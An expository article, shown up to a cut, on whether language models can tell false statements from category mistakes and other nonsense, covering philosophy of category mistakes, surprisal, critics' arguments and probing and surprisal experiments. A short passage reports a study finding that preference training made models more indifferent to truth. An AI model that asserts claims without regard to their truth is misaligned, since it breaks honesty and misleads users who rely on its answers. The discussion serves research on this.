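# Whether language models can tell false statements from nonsensical ones

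## False, impossible and meaningless statements, and what a language model computes

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step. People rely on those answers for facts, so researchers have asked what language models represent about truth. Part of that question is whether the models distinguish between two kinds of faulty statement. "Riga is located in Estonia" is false, because Riga is the capital of Latvia. "Riga is located in yesterday" is odd in a different way, because nobody could confirm or correct it with a map. Most people notice the difference at once. A language model might treat both sentences only as unlikely, and researchers disagree about whether models do more than that.

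### Five example sentences

| Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|
| Riga is located in Latvia | true |
| Riga is located in Estonia | false |
| Staakess is located in Marbate | well-formed, with invented names |
| Riga is located in yesterday | category mistake |
| In is Latvia Riga located | ungrammatical |

The first two sentences are truth-apt, meaning they can be true or false. The Staakess sentence has the same form, but its place names are made up. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) uses a version of it to represent statements that a model has no information to judge. The paper defines a statement as true for a model if the knowledge stored in training supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation, and neither if there is too little support for the statement or its negation. The Staakess sentence is "neither" because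 the model lacks information about it, even though anyone can understand the sentence.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) invented such names with a program that strings letters together according to which letter follows which in real names. It then checked the resulting place names against the GeoNames database and the web, and discarded any matches. These checks could not guarantee that a name was absent from the models' training text, which could not be inspected in full.

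A category mistake is a grammatical sentence that applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing. The example treats a day as a place. An impossible event, by contrast, would break a law of nature, but people can still imagine it. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of chilling a drink using fire. It calls chilling a drink using yesterday inconceivable, meaning that it makes no sense in any possible world. Riga being in Estonia is neither impossible nor inconceivable, since a different history could have put the border elsewhere.

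Three kinds of statement are easy to confuse with category mistakes. "Today is Tuesday and today is not Tuesday" is a contradiction, because each half makes sense but both cannot be true. "I am now lying" is a paradox, because if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. "The king of France is bald" has a failed presupposition, since it assumes that France has a king when it has none.

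### The dispute over category mistakes

Philosophers and linguists agree that category mistakes sound wrong, but have argued for most of a century about why. In *Categories*, Gilbert Ryle (1938) considered what can fill the gap in "so-and-so is in bed". Grammar requires a noun or equivalent, and "Saturday" is a noun, so "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical but absurd. Ryle concluded that whatever fills the gap must also be of the right logical type, and that otherwise the sentence is neither true nor false. The Riga example works the same way, because "yesterday" can follow a preposition, as in "since yesterday", but "is located in" must be followed by a place. Ryle preferred "absurd" to "nonsensical" because people also use "nonsensical" for noises such as "brillig" and for strings of words with no regular grammar. He ended by asking what the tests of absurdity are, but did not answer the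 question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and in 1965 that such sentences are ungrammatical. His later argument was that grammar must already mark which nouns name living things, since "the boy who" is grammatical and "the book who" is not. Similar markings could then rule out "Sincerity admires the boy". But Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and using the first with dates or the second with gloves produces a category mistake. To rule these out, grammar would need separate markings for grapes and socks, which no other grammatical rule requires. Category mistakes can also be part of an acceptable longer sentence, such as "John dreamt that the number two is green", whereas "John dreamt that rides boy the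 on" is still a jumble.

The most popular view has been that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless, and most linguists still seem to accept it. Its main difficulty is that whether a sentence is a category mistake can depend on context. "The thing I am thinking about is green" means something when the speaker is thinking of a pen, and it does not lose its meaning when the speaker thinks of the number two instead. Metaphor is also a problem for the view, because a critic who calls a poem pregnant and a listener who works out the compliment both seem to rely on what the words literally mean.

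Some philosophers therefore hold that these sentences have a meaning but no truth value. Timothy Williamson's argument against truth-value gaps is an objection to this view. Suppose the proposition that Riga is located in yesterday is neither true nor false. A proposition is true exactly when things are as it describes, so if this one is not true, Riga is not located in yesterday. A proposition is false exactly when things are not as it describes, so if this one is not false, it is not the case that Riga is not located in yesterday. These two conclusions contradict each other. Defenders of gaps can reply that the two principles about truth and falsity do not always hold, and paradoxes such as "I am now lying" give them an independent reason to think so.

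On the remaining view, category mistakes are ordinary sentences that are true or false. Arthur Prior and W. V. Quine held this view in the 1950s and 1960s, and Quine dismissed the opposing view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Ofra Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, agrees that category mistakes have truth values but thinks the revulsion needs explaining. (She also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, so its assessment of the rival views comes from someone who defends one of them.) On her account, "The number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour, and it sounds odd because speakers take for granted that it has none. This explains why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as bad, and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much better. The account also allows for degrees of oddness, since a rock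 thinking about relativity is less jarring than a number doing so. Magidor also gives the example "Space-time is curved", which was true before Einstein but would plausibly have passed for a category mistake then.

Manuel García-Carpintero, who reviewed Magidor's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepted its presupposition account of why sentences like "Two is green" sound odd, but objected to assigning them truth values. "Mallory reached the summit of Everest" is true or false even if nobody can ever find out which, because something happened on the mountain. But he could think of no way, other than stipulation, of ever finding out whether two is green. The objection has force, but it doesn't affect the explanation of the oddness.

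If category mistakes are simply false, then "Riga is located in Estonia" and "Riga is located in yesterday" have the same truth value, and nonsensical sentences have to be distinguished from other false sentences in some other way. On Magidor's account, the difference would be whether their presuppositions hold or fail. Negation gives a rough test whether or not category mistakes are false. "Riga is not located in Estonia" is an ordinary true sentence, whereas "Riga is not located in yesterday" is as strange as the original. It is less clear that this strangeness is of a special kind. *Category Mistakes Electrified (2024)* reviews relevant recordings of the brain's electrical responses, but one much-studied response, the N400, often follows words that are merely unexpected.

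### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while an invented name such as "Staakess" is usually split into several. At each step, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Multiplying these probabilities in order gives the string probability, the probability of an exact sequence of words. This is the chain rule:

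P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as simply a probability distribution over strings. It includes a toy language whose only letter is "a". The empty string has probability 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. English has far more possible strings of each length, and their probabilities must also add up to 1, so almost any particular sentence, true or false, has a tiny probability.

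Because the numbers are so small, researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means half the probability. Suppose, with invented figures and one token per word, that a model gives "Riga" a probability of 1 in 65,536 as a first word, then "is" 1 in 8, "located" 1 in 32 and "in" 1 in 2. The surprisals are 16, 3, 5 and 1 bits, or 25 in all. The last word then makes the difference:

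| Last word | Probability at that point | Surprisal of the word | Surprisal of the sentence | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 26 bits | about 1 in 67 million |
| Estonia | 1 in 128 | 7 bits | 32 bits | about 1 in 4.3 billion |
| yesterday | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 45 bits | about 1 in 35 trillion |

Longer strings tend to have higher total surprisal, so Hu, Sosa and Ullman averaged over the tokens of each phrase ending they compared. Factors other than length also make surprisal hard to interpret. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) attribute a string's probability to how likely anyone is to express the message and whether the writer made an error in putting it into words. A grammatical string can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unusual. GPT-2, a small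 model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

A language model computes probabilities in its last step. Before that, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Two sentences with equally low probability can have quite different hidden states, so researchers look there for distinctions that the probabilities might hide. Their usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as truth, from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It learns the weights from statements that people have labelled, which is a problem when the model lacks the knowledge behind the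 labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. A model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no information that contradicts the statement, so a probe trained to label it false may learn something other than what the model has stored.

A model's probabilities also depend on how it was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given "Paris is the capital of", it estimates how such text continues. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of helpful responses, and then commonly reward it for responses that people prefer. If asked which country Paris is the capital of, the assistant assigns probabilities that reflect this training to give good answers.

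### The probability of a sentence and the probability of a fact

The word "probability" can therefore refer to how likely someone is to write a sentence or to how likely the sentence is to be true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model completing "The coin landed on" gives "heads" a probability that matches how often people write it there, which need not be 60%. A model that has to guess the next toss should always guess heads, because that guess is right most often, so it should give "heads" a probability close to 100%. A user who wants to know the coin's actual bias does better to ask the model to state the chance in words or figures.

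What people write doesn't reliably reflect what is true. Language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. People also write down false beliefs. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about a tenth of American adults said the Earth is flat, and a model that mirrored the public would confidently assert this in about one conversation in ten. If a model were trained only on faithful reports, with each event reported as often as it occurs, the probability it gave a sentence would match the probability of the event described, but no real collection of text is like that. Asking a model to state a probability doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better than those taken from token probabilities. Poor calibration means, for example, that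 claims given a probability of 70% do not turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

In the invented calculation, "Riga is located in Latvia" has a string probability of 1 in 67 million, while the probability that it is true is practically 1. The probabilities that a statement and its negation are true must add up to 1, but their string probabilities don't have to. "Riga is not located in Estonia" is true, but its string probability is low because hardly anyone has a reason to write it. "Riga is located in yesterday" also has a string probability, but the probability that it is true is zero if the sentence is simply false, and undefined if Ryle was right.

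## The argument that a ranking of text by probability cannot register falsehood

Several critics of language models have argued that a program that only ranks text by probability cannot represent truth, or cannot tell the possible from the impossible. If they are right, such a program might treat "Riga is located in Estonia" and "Riga is located in yesterday" as unlikely strings that differ only in how unlikely they are.

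### Published versions of the argument

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and "trade merely in probabilities". In their example, a program may predict that an apple will fall when someone lets go of it, but an explanation also includes the fact that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, machine learning provides descriptions and predictions but no such knowledge of what could and could not happen.

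The essay's remark about the impossible is partly about the lack of restrictions on what these programs can learn, though read alone it seems to concern events, such as chilling a drink using fire. The next sentence criticizes the programs for learning "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Chomsky has long held that people, by contrast, are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. The essay then adds that machine learning systems can learn both that the Earth is flat and that it is round. But a program with no restrictions on what it can learn might still distinguish an impossible event from an ordinary one once it had learned about the world.

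In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, a blog post from the same month, Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, replied that a model could learn false facts from false training data, and asked "how could it be otherwise?" He also tested the essay's suggestion that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to people. ChatGPT seemed to interpret the sentence correctly. Aaronson's point about training data shows that learning falsehoods is not a defect unique to machines. A child who grows up among people who think the Earth is flat may believe them, but can still tell their claims from gibberish.

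Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt held that a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. The Glasgow philosophers argued that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. ChatGPT differs from a rock, which does not care about truth either, because it produces text that looks like statements of fact. The philosophers accepted that a model may be right more often than chance because the people who wrote its training text were, but they pointed out that a good bullshitter may be too.

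But someone who doesn't care about the truth may still be able to recognise it. A student who pads out an essay can usually tell a false sentence from a meaningless one, and may use either. So even if the Glasgow philosophers are right about ChatGPT's indifference, it doesn't follow that ChatGPT cannot tell falsehood from nonsense.

Mácha (2026) argues in *Language Without Propositions* that a language model has no concept of truth, unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands the standard of truth and ignores it. He builds on a remark that the psychologist Steven Pinker made in a conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins. Pinker said that models make up facts because they blend things that tend to occur together, and that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is the true or false claim that a statement expresses.

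Mácha separates two problems. The truth source problem is that nobody has reliably marked the true statements in the training text or in what users type, so a model has no dependable way to identify them. The truth representation problem is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth belongs to whole propositions. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their words into false ones, and a model that could represent propositions would still need a source of true ones.

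Mácha's version has the clearest consequences for nonsense. If a model represents nothing that can be true or false, it cannot distinguish false sentences from those that are neither true nor false. A model that only lacks knowledge of the facts might be able to, since it could have learned that yesterday is not a place without having learned where Riga is.

### The premises and their readings

The common argument about falsehood and nonsense has roughly this form:

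1. A language model deals only in the probabilities of pieces of text.
2. False sentences and senseless sentences are both improbable pieces of text.
3. The probability of a piece of text does not reveal why it is improbable.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot distinguish falsehood from nonsense.

The first premise can be read as a claim about how developers train models, what happens inside them, or their output probabilities. On any of these readings, the argument needs another premise to reach its conclusion.

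| Subject of the claim | What the first premise then means | What the argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | Training rewards the prediction of text, whether or not the text is true | Models learn only the distinctions that their training goal mentions |
| Hidden states | Nothing inside a model represents truth or sense | Evidence from inside models |
| Output probabilities | A model's only output is a set of probabilities for text | No probability in the whole ranking depends on whether a sentence is false or senseless |

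### The training goal

Developers train a base model by repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that comes next, whether the text is an encyclopedia or a hoax. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this training objective as having no built-in preference for truth, and reports that in controlled experiments it did not filter out mutually consistent falsehoods. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further and concludes that truth is not a relevant criterion for chatbots' responses and that, strictly speaking, language models cannot make mistakes.

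*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies the argument to assistants, which developers also train by rewarding responses that people prefer. It holds that these preferences concern fluency, helpfulness and tone, so truth "carries no gradient", meaning a more accurate answer earns no more reward. That is too strong, because people often prefer a correct answer when they can recognise one. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha quotes, says this stage of training rewards true answers, though imperfectly. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which proposed a numerical index of models' indifference to truth, found that training on human feedback significantly increased bullshit in their answers. If further training can make a model more or less indifferent to truth, then ranking text by probability does not by itself determine how indifferent it is.

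For base models, the claim about the training goal is correct. But models learn many distinctions that aren't part of that goal, including grammar. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger base model from Meta, on pairs of English sentences in which only one was grammatical. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time, although nobody had labelled the grammatical sentences in their training text. Knowing grammar makes the next word easier to predict, and knowing facts may too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a theory of how next-word training can produce a truth signal.

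Chalmers similarly suggests that the best possible prediction of text may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that "best" here means statistically most accurate, and that some true claims are less probable than false ones. The most probable sentence is therefore not always true, but a good predictor may still need to keep track of the truth. For example, a false claim can appear both in a conspiracy theorist's post and in an article debunking it, and a model that has stored the correct answer can better predict how the article continues.

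### What happens inside the model

Hidden states can differ even when output probabilities do not, so the probabilities alone cannot show that a model represents nothing about truth. Mácha offers evidence about models' internal states, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Pinker's remark.

He defines a proposition as a discrete unit that can combine with others and meets three conditions. It has a truth value, or a probability of being true. An engineer can find it and change it independently of others. Something, such as the training goal or a curated store of facts, links it to a checkable state of affairs.

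His most concrete evidence concerns whether one fact in a model can change independently of another. In an experiment he describes, a model completed "The capital of Namibia is" with "Namibia", and researchers edited it to answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. The model had apparently stored the two facts in overlapping ways.

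A model with overlapping storage can still distinguish true, false and senseless sentences. The experiment shows how hard it is to change one stored fact without disturbing another, and human memory might not pass the same test. Mácha also accepts that current models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors (lists of numbers). He cites studies that found directions associated with factual content in models' hidden states. He therefore objects mainly to how models store propositions, and he proposes that future models give each simple proposition something close to its own vector.

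Mácha mistakenly writes that a model's middle layers, where some researchers have located stored facts, are created during the training that follows the base model. A base model already has all its layers, and next-word training sets the numbers in every one of them.

Mácha also argues that models make too many things up to be interpreted as having beliefs. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that an interpreter can attribute beliefs to a speaker only if most of what the speaker holds true is true by the interpreter's own standards. Chalmers had already pointed out that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Their disagreement depends partly on how often models are wrong, for which Mácha gives no overall figure.

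### Why a low probability is ambiguous

The claim about output probabilities is correct if it is limited to the string probability of a single sentence. That number can be low for quite different reasons:

| Sentence | Why it is unlikely |
|---|---|
| Riga is located in Estonia | It is false |
| Riga is located in yesterday | It makes no sense |
| In is Latvia Riga located | It is ungrammatical |
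| Riga is not located in Estonia | It is true, but people rarely have a reason to write it |

False sentences can also be more probable than true ones. Mácha says that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains is much more common in large collections of text than the correct statement that they use all of their brains. He cites only a 2011 study of digitised books for this comparison, and a simple count would include every article that begins "It is a myth that humans use 10% of their brains". Still, the example is plausible, because people have little reason to write that humans use their whole brains except to correct the myth. Mácha also cites a finding that in large text collections from before 2020, Pluto is called the ninth planet far more often than a dwarf planet. A model that predicted such text perfectly would give the outdated sentence the higher probability.

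No probability cut-off could therefore separate true sentences from false ones. It could not isolate the senseless sentences either, since a long, accurate sentence about a minor Latvian river may well be less probable than the short "Riga is located in yesterday".

### Message and form

The distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between a string's message and errors in its wording helps to explain why the ambiguity is harder to remove for truth than for grammar. Their formula for string probability is:

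P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The sum covers every message and both values of g, because the same string could come from different messages. For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages.

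Errors are rare, so almost all the probability of a grammatical string comes from its own message, and P(s) is close to P(m). A string with one error gets most of its probability from the message of the nearest correct sentence, multiplied by the chance that a writer makes that particular error. Suppose, with invented figures, that this chance is 1 in 1,000. Two messages of different popularity would then give:

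| | Common message | Rare message |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Same sentence with one error | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

For each message, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence with the rare message. GPT-2's probabilities for "The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge" follow the same pattern.

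Researchers who want to test a model's grammar therefore compare two sentences with nearly the same message, one of which contains an error. The message is then about equally probable in both, so any difference in the sentences' probabilities comes mostly from the error. The 80% result came from such pairs. When Hu and colleagues instead pooled all the English sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no separation. Even that figure came from the best of several scores, some of which adjusted for length or word frequency.

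This method cannot isolate truth, because whether a sentence is true depends on its message. "Riga is located in Latvia" and "Riga is located in Estonia" are both grammatical, but they express different messages, one true and one false. Two sentences that express exactly the same message about the same situation are either both true or both false. Any comparison between a true sentence and a false one therefore also compares two messages, and people may express one more often than the other for reasons unrelated to truth. Matching the length and vocabulary of the sentences removes some of these other influences but cannot make the messages the same. Truth may still affect measured probabilities on average, since people mostly try to write what they believe.

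Nonsense is also hard to place in the formula. If "Riga is located in yesterday" has a meaning, it expresses a message that almost nobody wants to convey, as do a great many falsehoods. If it is meaningless, it has no message of its own, so by Hu and colleagues' definitions it would count as ungrammatical, and its probability would come from people who meant to write something else.

### The reply from sentences about truth

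The main logical reply to the argument is that a language model ranks all text, and some text is about whether other text is true. People respond to each other with "That is true", "That is false" and "That makes no sense". To predict what they write, a model has to estimate how likely each of these comments is after a given statement:

P(comment | statement) = P(statement followed by comment) / P(statement)

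Dividing by the probability of the statement removes the effect of its own rarity. A model could then produce figures like these, which are invented:

| Statement | "That is true." | "That is false." | "That makes no sense." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is located in Latvia | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Riga is located in Estonia | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Riga is located in yesterday | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 |

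The statements about Estonia and yesterday are both improbable, but different comments are most likely to follow them. The myth about the brain would also stand out, however often people repeat it, if "That is a myth" were a likely comment after it. So a ranking of text can reflect the difference between true, false and senseless sentences, even though the probability of a single sentence doesn't show why it is unlikely. The argument therefore doesn't prove that such a ranking cannot register falsehood.

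Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a related result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Merrill and colleagues first considered speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe, and proved that in text from such speakers, x entails y exactly when x followed by y is as probable as x repeated twice.

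Suppose a third of speakers believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. They can say only "at least one cat" or "at least two cats". At each step, a speaker either stops or says a sentence they believe, with equal probability for each option. Everyone who says "at least two" believes both sentences, so they next say "at least one" a third of the time and repeat "at least two" a third of the time. These probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". After saying "at least one", speakers repeat it 13 times in 30 but say "at least two" only 4 times in 30, because those who think John has one cat never say "at least two". These probabilities differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

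Real people try not to repeat themselves, so Merrill and colleagues also proved a version for speakers who aim to be informative and brief. In text from these speakers, x entails y exactly when:

P(x y) / P(x, then end of text) = P(y y) / P(y, then end of text)

Roughly, this means that adding y after x is as redundant as saying y twice. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) restates the test as a score based on the logarithms of these probabilities, where a score near zero means entailment.

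The proof supports the reply because entailment is a matter of meaning, and the test detects it using only the probabilities of text. But the test does not show which sentences are true, because the speakers say what they believe and their beliefs can be wrong. The proof also assumes that every sentence is true in some possible situation, which excludes contradictions and descriptions of inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink using yesterday.

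The proof is also about an ideal model that has learned the probabilities of text perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that if someone simply counted sentences, testing four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as much. The test might need less text with a language model, which can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues suspected that the models of 2022 did not estimate the probabilities of rare text well enough.

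### What the reply leaves unproved

The invented table shows what a ranking could look like, and actual models may have learned something different. People seldom write literal category mistakes, so there are few examples of replies to them. People also say "That makes no sense" about plans they dislike and claims they think are false. A model would have to infer from indirect evidence that this reply suits "Riga is located in yesterday" better than "Riga is located in Estonia".

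The model might simply learn to make "That makes no sense" more likely after any sufficiently surprising sentence. The comment's probability would then add no information beyond the surprisal of the sentence itself. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare senseless sentences with true and false ones that are equally surprising.

Even if a ranking separated the comments, it would still reflect what people call true. When nearly everyone believes a myth, "That is true" is a likely response to it.

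A failure on such comments would also not prove that a model lacks the distinction. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned the rules of a language and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Similarly, a model may treat false and senseless sentences differently without having learned which comments people attach to them.

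The reply also leaves unanswered Mácha's concern that truth does not constrain what models write. A model can give "That is false" a high probability after a sentence and still produce that sentence. If someone asks a base model to continue a blog post that promotes the brain myth, the most probable continuation may well repeat the myth, even if the model would give a high probability to "That is a myth" as a reader's comment on the post.

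## Whether sentence probability separates the unlikely, the impossible and the nonsensical

In one set of experiments, language models on average gave nonsensical descriptions a lower probability than impossible ones, and impossible descriptions a lower probability than unlikely ones. But in other experiments, models often gave a higher probability to a nonsensical sentence than to an unlikely one, because the nonsensical sentence's last word was more closely related to the words before it.

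### Four classes of event

The examples of chilling a drink using fire and chilling a drink using yesterday come from experiments that three cognitive scientists reported in 2025. They wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", and gave each opening four endings:

| Class | Meaning | Chilling a drink using … |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and common | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but uncommon | snow |
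| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any possible world | yesterday |

Every inconceivable phrase puts an abstract noun where the opening needs something physical. In another example, someone bakes a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable).

The researchers first asked 149 people to sort the phrases into the four classes, taking every phrase literally. People's choices matched the researchers' labels 96% of the time for probable phrases, 83% for inconceivable ones, 63% for impossible ones and 55% for improbable ones. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring classes. People called the impossible phrases inconceivable 24% of the time and improbable 12% of the time, and they called the inconceivable phrases impossible 16% of the time. Some overlap between the classes in a model's probabilities may therefore come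 from unclear phrases rather than a fault in the model.

Another 50 people answered questions such as "How likely is it for someone to bake a cake inside a sigh?" by moving a slider from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 100 (extremely likely). The average ratings were:

| Class | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Probable | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 4.2 |

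People's likelihood ratings for impossible and nonsensical events did not differ significantly. People can usually tell the two kinds of event apart, so they probably don't do it just by judging the nonsensical one less likely. But the slider could not record differences between very small probabilities. Someone who thought that chilling a drink with fire was a million times likelier than chilling one with yesterday would still have put both at the bottom. The researchers accepted that people might agree on a ranking if asked for one directly, as they do when they compare levitating a feather with levitating a rock.

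### Surprisal across the four classes

For language models, the researchers measured the surprisal of each ending after its opening:

S(ending | opening) = −log P(ending | opening)

They averaged this over the tokens of the ending. All the versions of a phrase share an opening, so the rarity of the opening doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers also put a full stop after every ending, because a nonsensical phrase can start to make sense if it continues. For example, "washing your hair with applause" makes sense if it is followed by "playing on a speaker in the bathroom". As a baseline, they added a fifth ending that made each phrase ungrammatical, as in "chilling a drink using at".

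They tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, all base models. The models ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

A model may give an ending a low probability just because the ending is rare. For example, it may give "an airfryer" a lower probability than "an oven" after "baking a cake using" because people write about air fryers less often in general. Experimenters usually control for this by using each ending in every class, so that a word that is improbable after one opening is probable after another. That doesn't work for "yesterday", because people can't use it for any physical task. The researchers instead counted how often each ending appears in Dolma, a 2.6-trillion-token collection of text, and adjusted for the counts in their analysis. The inconceivable endings were more common than the possible and impossible ones,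 so rarity could not explain a high surprisal for them.

Every GPT-2 and Llama 3 model had the lowest average surprisal for probable endings, followed by improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical ones. The table gives the adjusted gaps between neighbouring classes for the smallest and largest models, and for a word-counting program that the researchers used for comparison:

| Increase in average surprisal | Word-counting program | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) |
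|---|---|---|---|
| From probable to improbable | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| From improbable to impossible | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| From impossible to inconceivable | 0.39 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| From inconceivable to ungrammatical | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this kind of software, a gap of 1.30 means the larger Llama 3 model gave each token of an inconceivable ending a probability about 3.7 times lower than each token of an impossible one. This difference is modest, since the model's probabilities for single tokens can differ by factors of millions.

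In the adjustment for frequency, more common endings had higher surprisal than rarer ones in the same class, the reverse of the usual effect. This may be because long endings are rarer than short ones, but their later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which lowers their average surprisal. The order of the classes doesn't depend on the adjustment, since the raw averages fell in the same order.

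### Counting words and learning from text

The word-counting program tested whether a model could produce the ordering just by memorizing which words had followed which. To estimate the next token, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in Dolma and counts what came after it. Its gaps between types of ending were small. Only the gap between inconceivable and ungrammatical endings was statistically significant, and only narrowly, while two others narrowly missed significance.

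Counting has trouble with events that never happen. If neither "fire" nor "yesterday" has ever followed the matching words in the collection, the program has no basis for rating one as more probable than the other. GPT-2 and Llama 3 do rate one as more probable, so they must be generalising from other text. They may still rely on loose associations between words, such as the tendency of "chilling" and "ice" to appear in the same paragraphs. The program's failure does not rule this out, because it counted only exact sequences and could not use such associations.

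The researchers also tested OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at ten points in its training, from 2 billion tokens of text to 2 trillion. Ungrammatical endings separated from the rest first. Impossible endings then separated from inconceivable ones, and probable endings from improbable ones. Improbable and impossible endings separated last. OLMo, at least, learned that yesterday is the wrong sort of thing for chilling a drink before it learned that snow would work and fire would not. Young children also struggle to tell the improbable from the impossible, but the researchers warned against treating a model's training as a copy of child development.

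They considered two explanations of how a person or program might separate the impossible from the inconceivable. The difference could be one of kind, like a type error in computing. A square-root program can process 45 but rejects "dog" because "dog" is not a number. Someone reading "chilling a drink using yesterday" might hit a similar error before considering how likely the event is. Alternatively, the difference could be one of degree, with nonsense at the far end of a single scale of improbability.

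The researchers thought that differences of degree best explained the models' behaviour and differences of kind best explained people's. Across all the classes, people rated phrases with higher surprisal as less likely. But among impossible and inconceivable phrases, surprisal varied widely while almost all the ratings were near zero. The researchers did not claim to have settled the matter. A language model's outputs are probabilities, so they would form a graded scale even if something like a type error occurred in its hidden states.

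### Related words and possible events

Researchers at MIT and the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that language models gave "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer." The explorer sentence describes a strange but possible event, while the brake sentence makes no sense because a brake cannot give anyone anything.

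They called sentences of the second kind impossible, but each describes an object doing something that only a person or animal could do, which makes it a category mistake. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes the same sentences as inconceivable. The original experiments therefore tested whether models assign a higher probability to an unusual event than to nonsense. That should be easier than assigning it a higher probability than an impossible event, such as chilling a drink with fire.

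The researchers suspected that models had done well on earlier tests for the wrong reason. In most pairs of sentences, the possible ending is also typical, and it is closely related to the words before it. A model could choose the right sentence without using any information about possibility. To separate these properties, the experiments used endings of five kinds. In this table, only "explorer" and "brake" come from the experiments, and the other endings illustrate the design:

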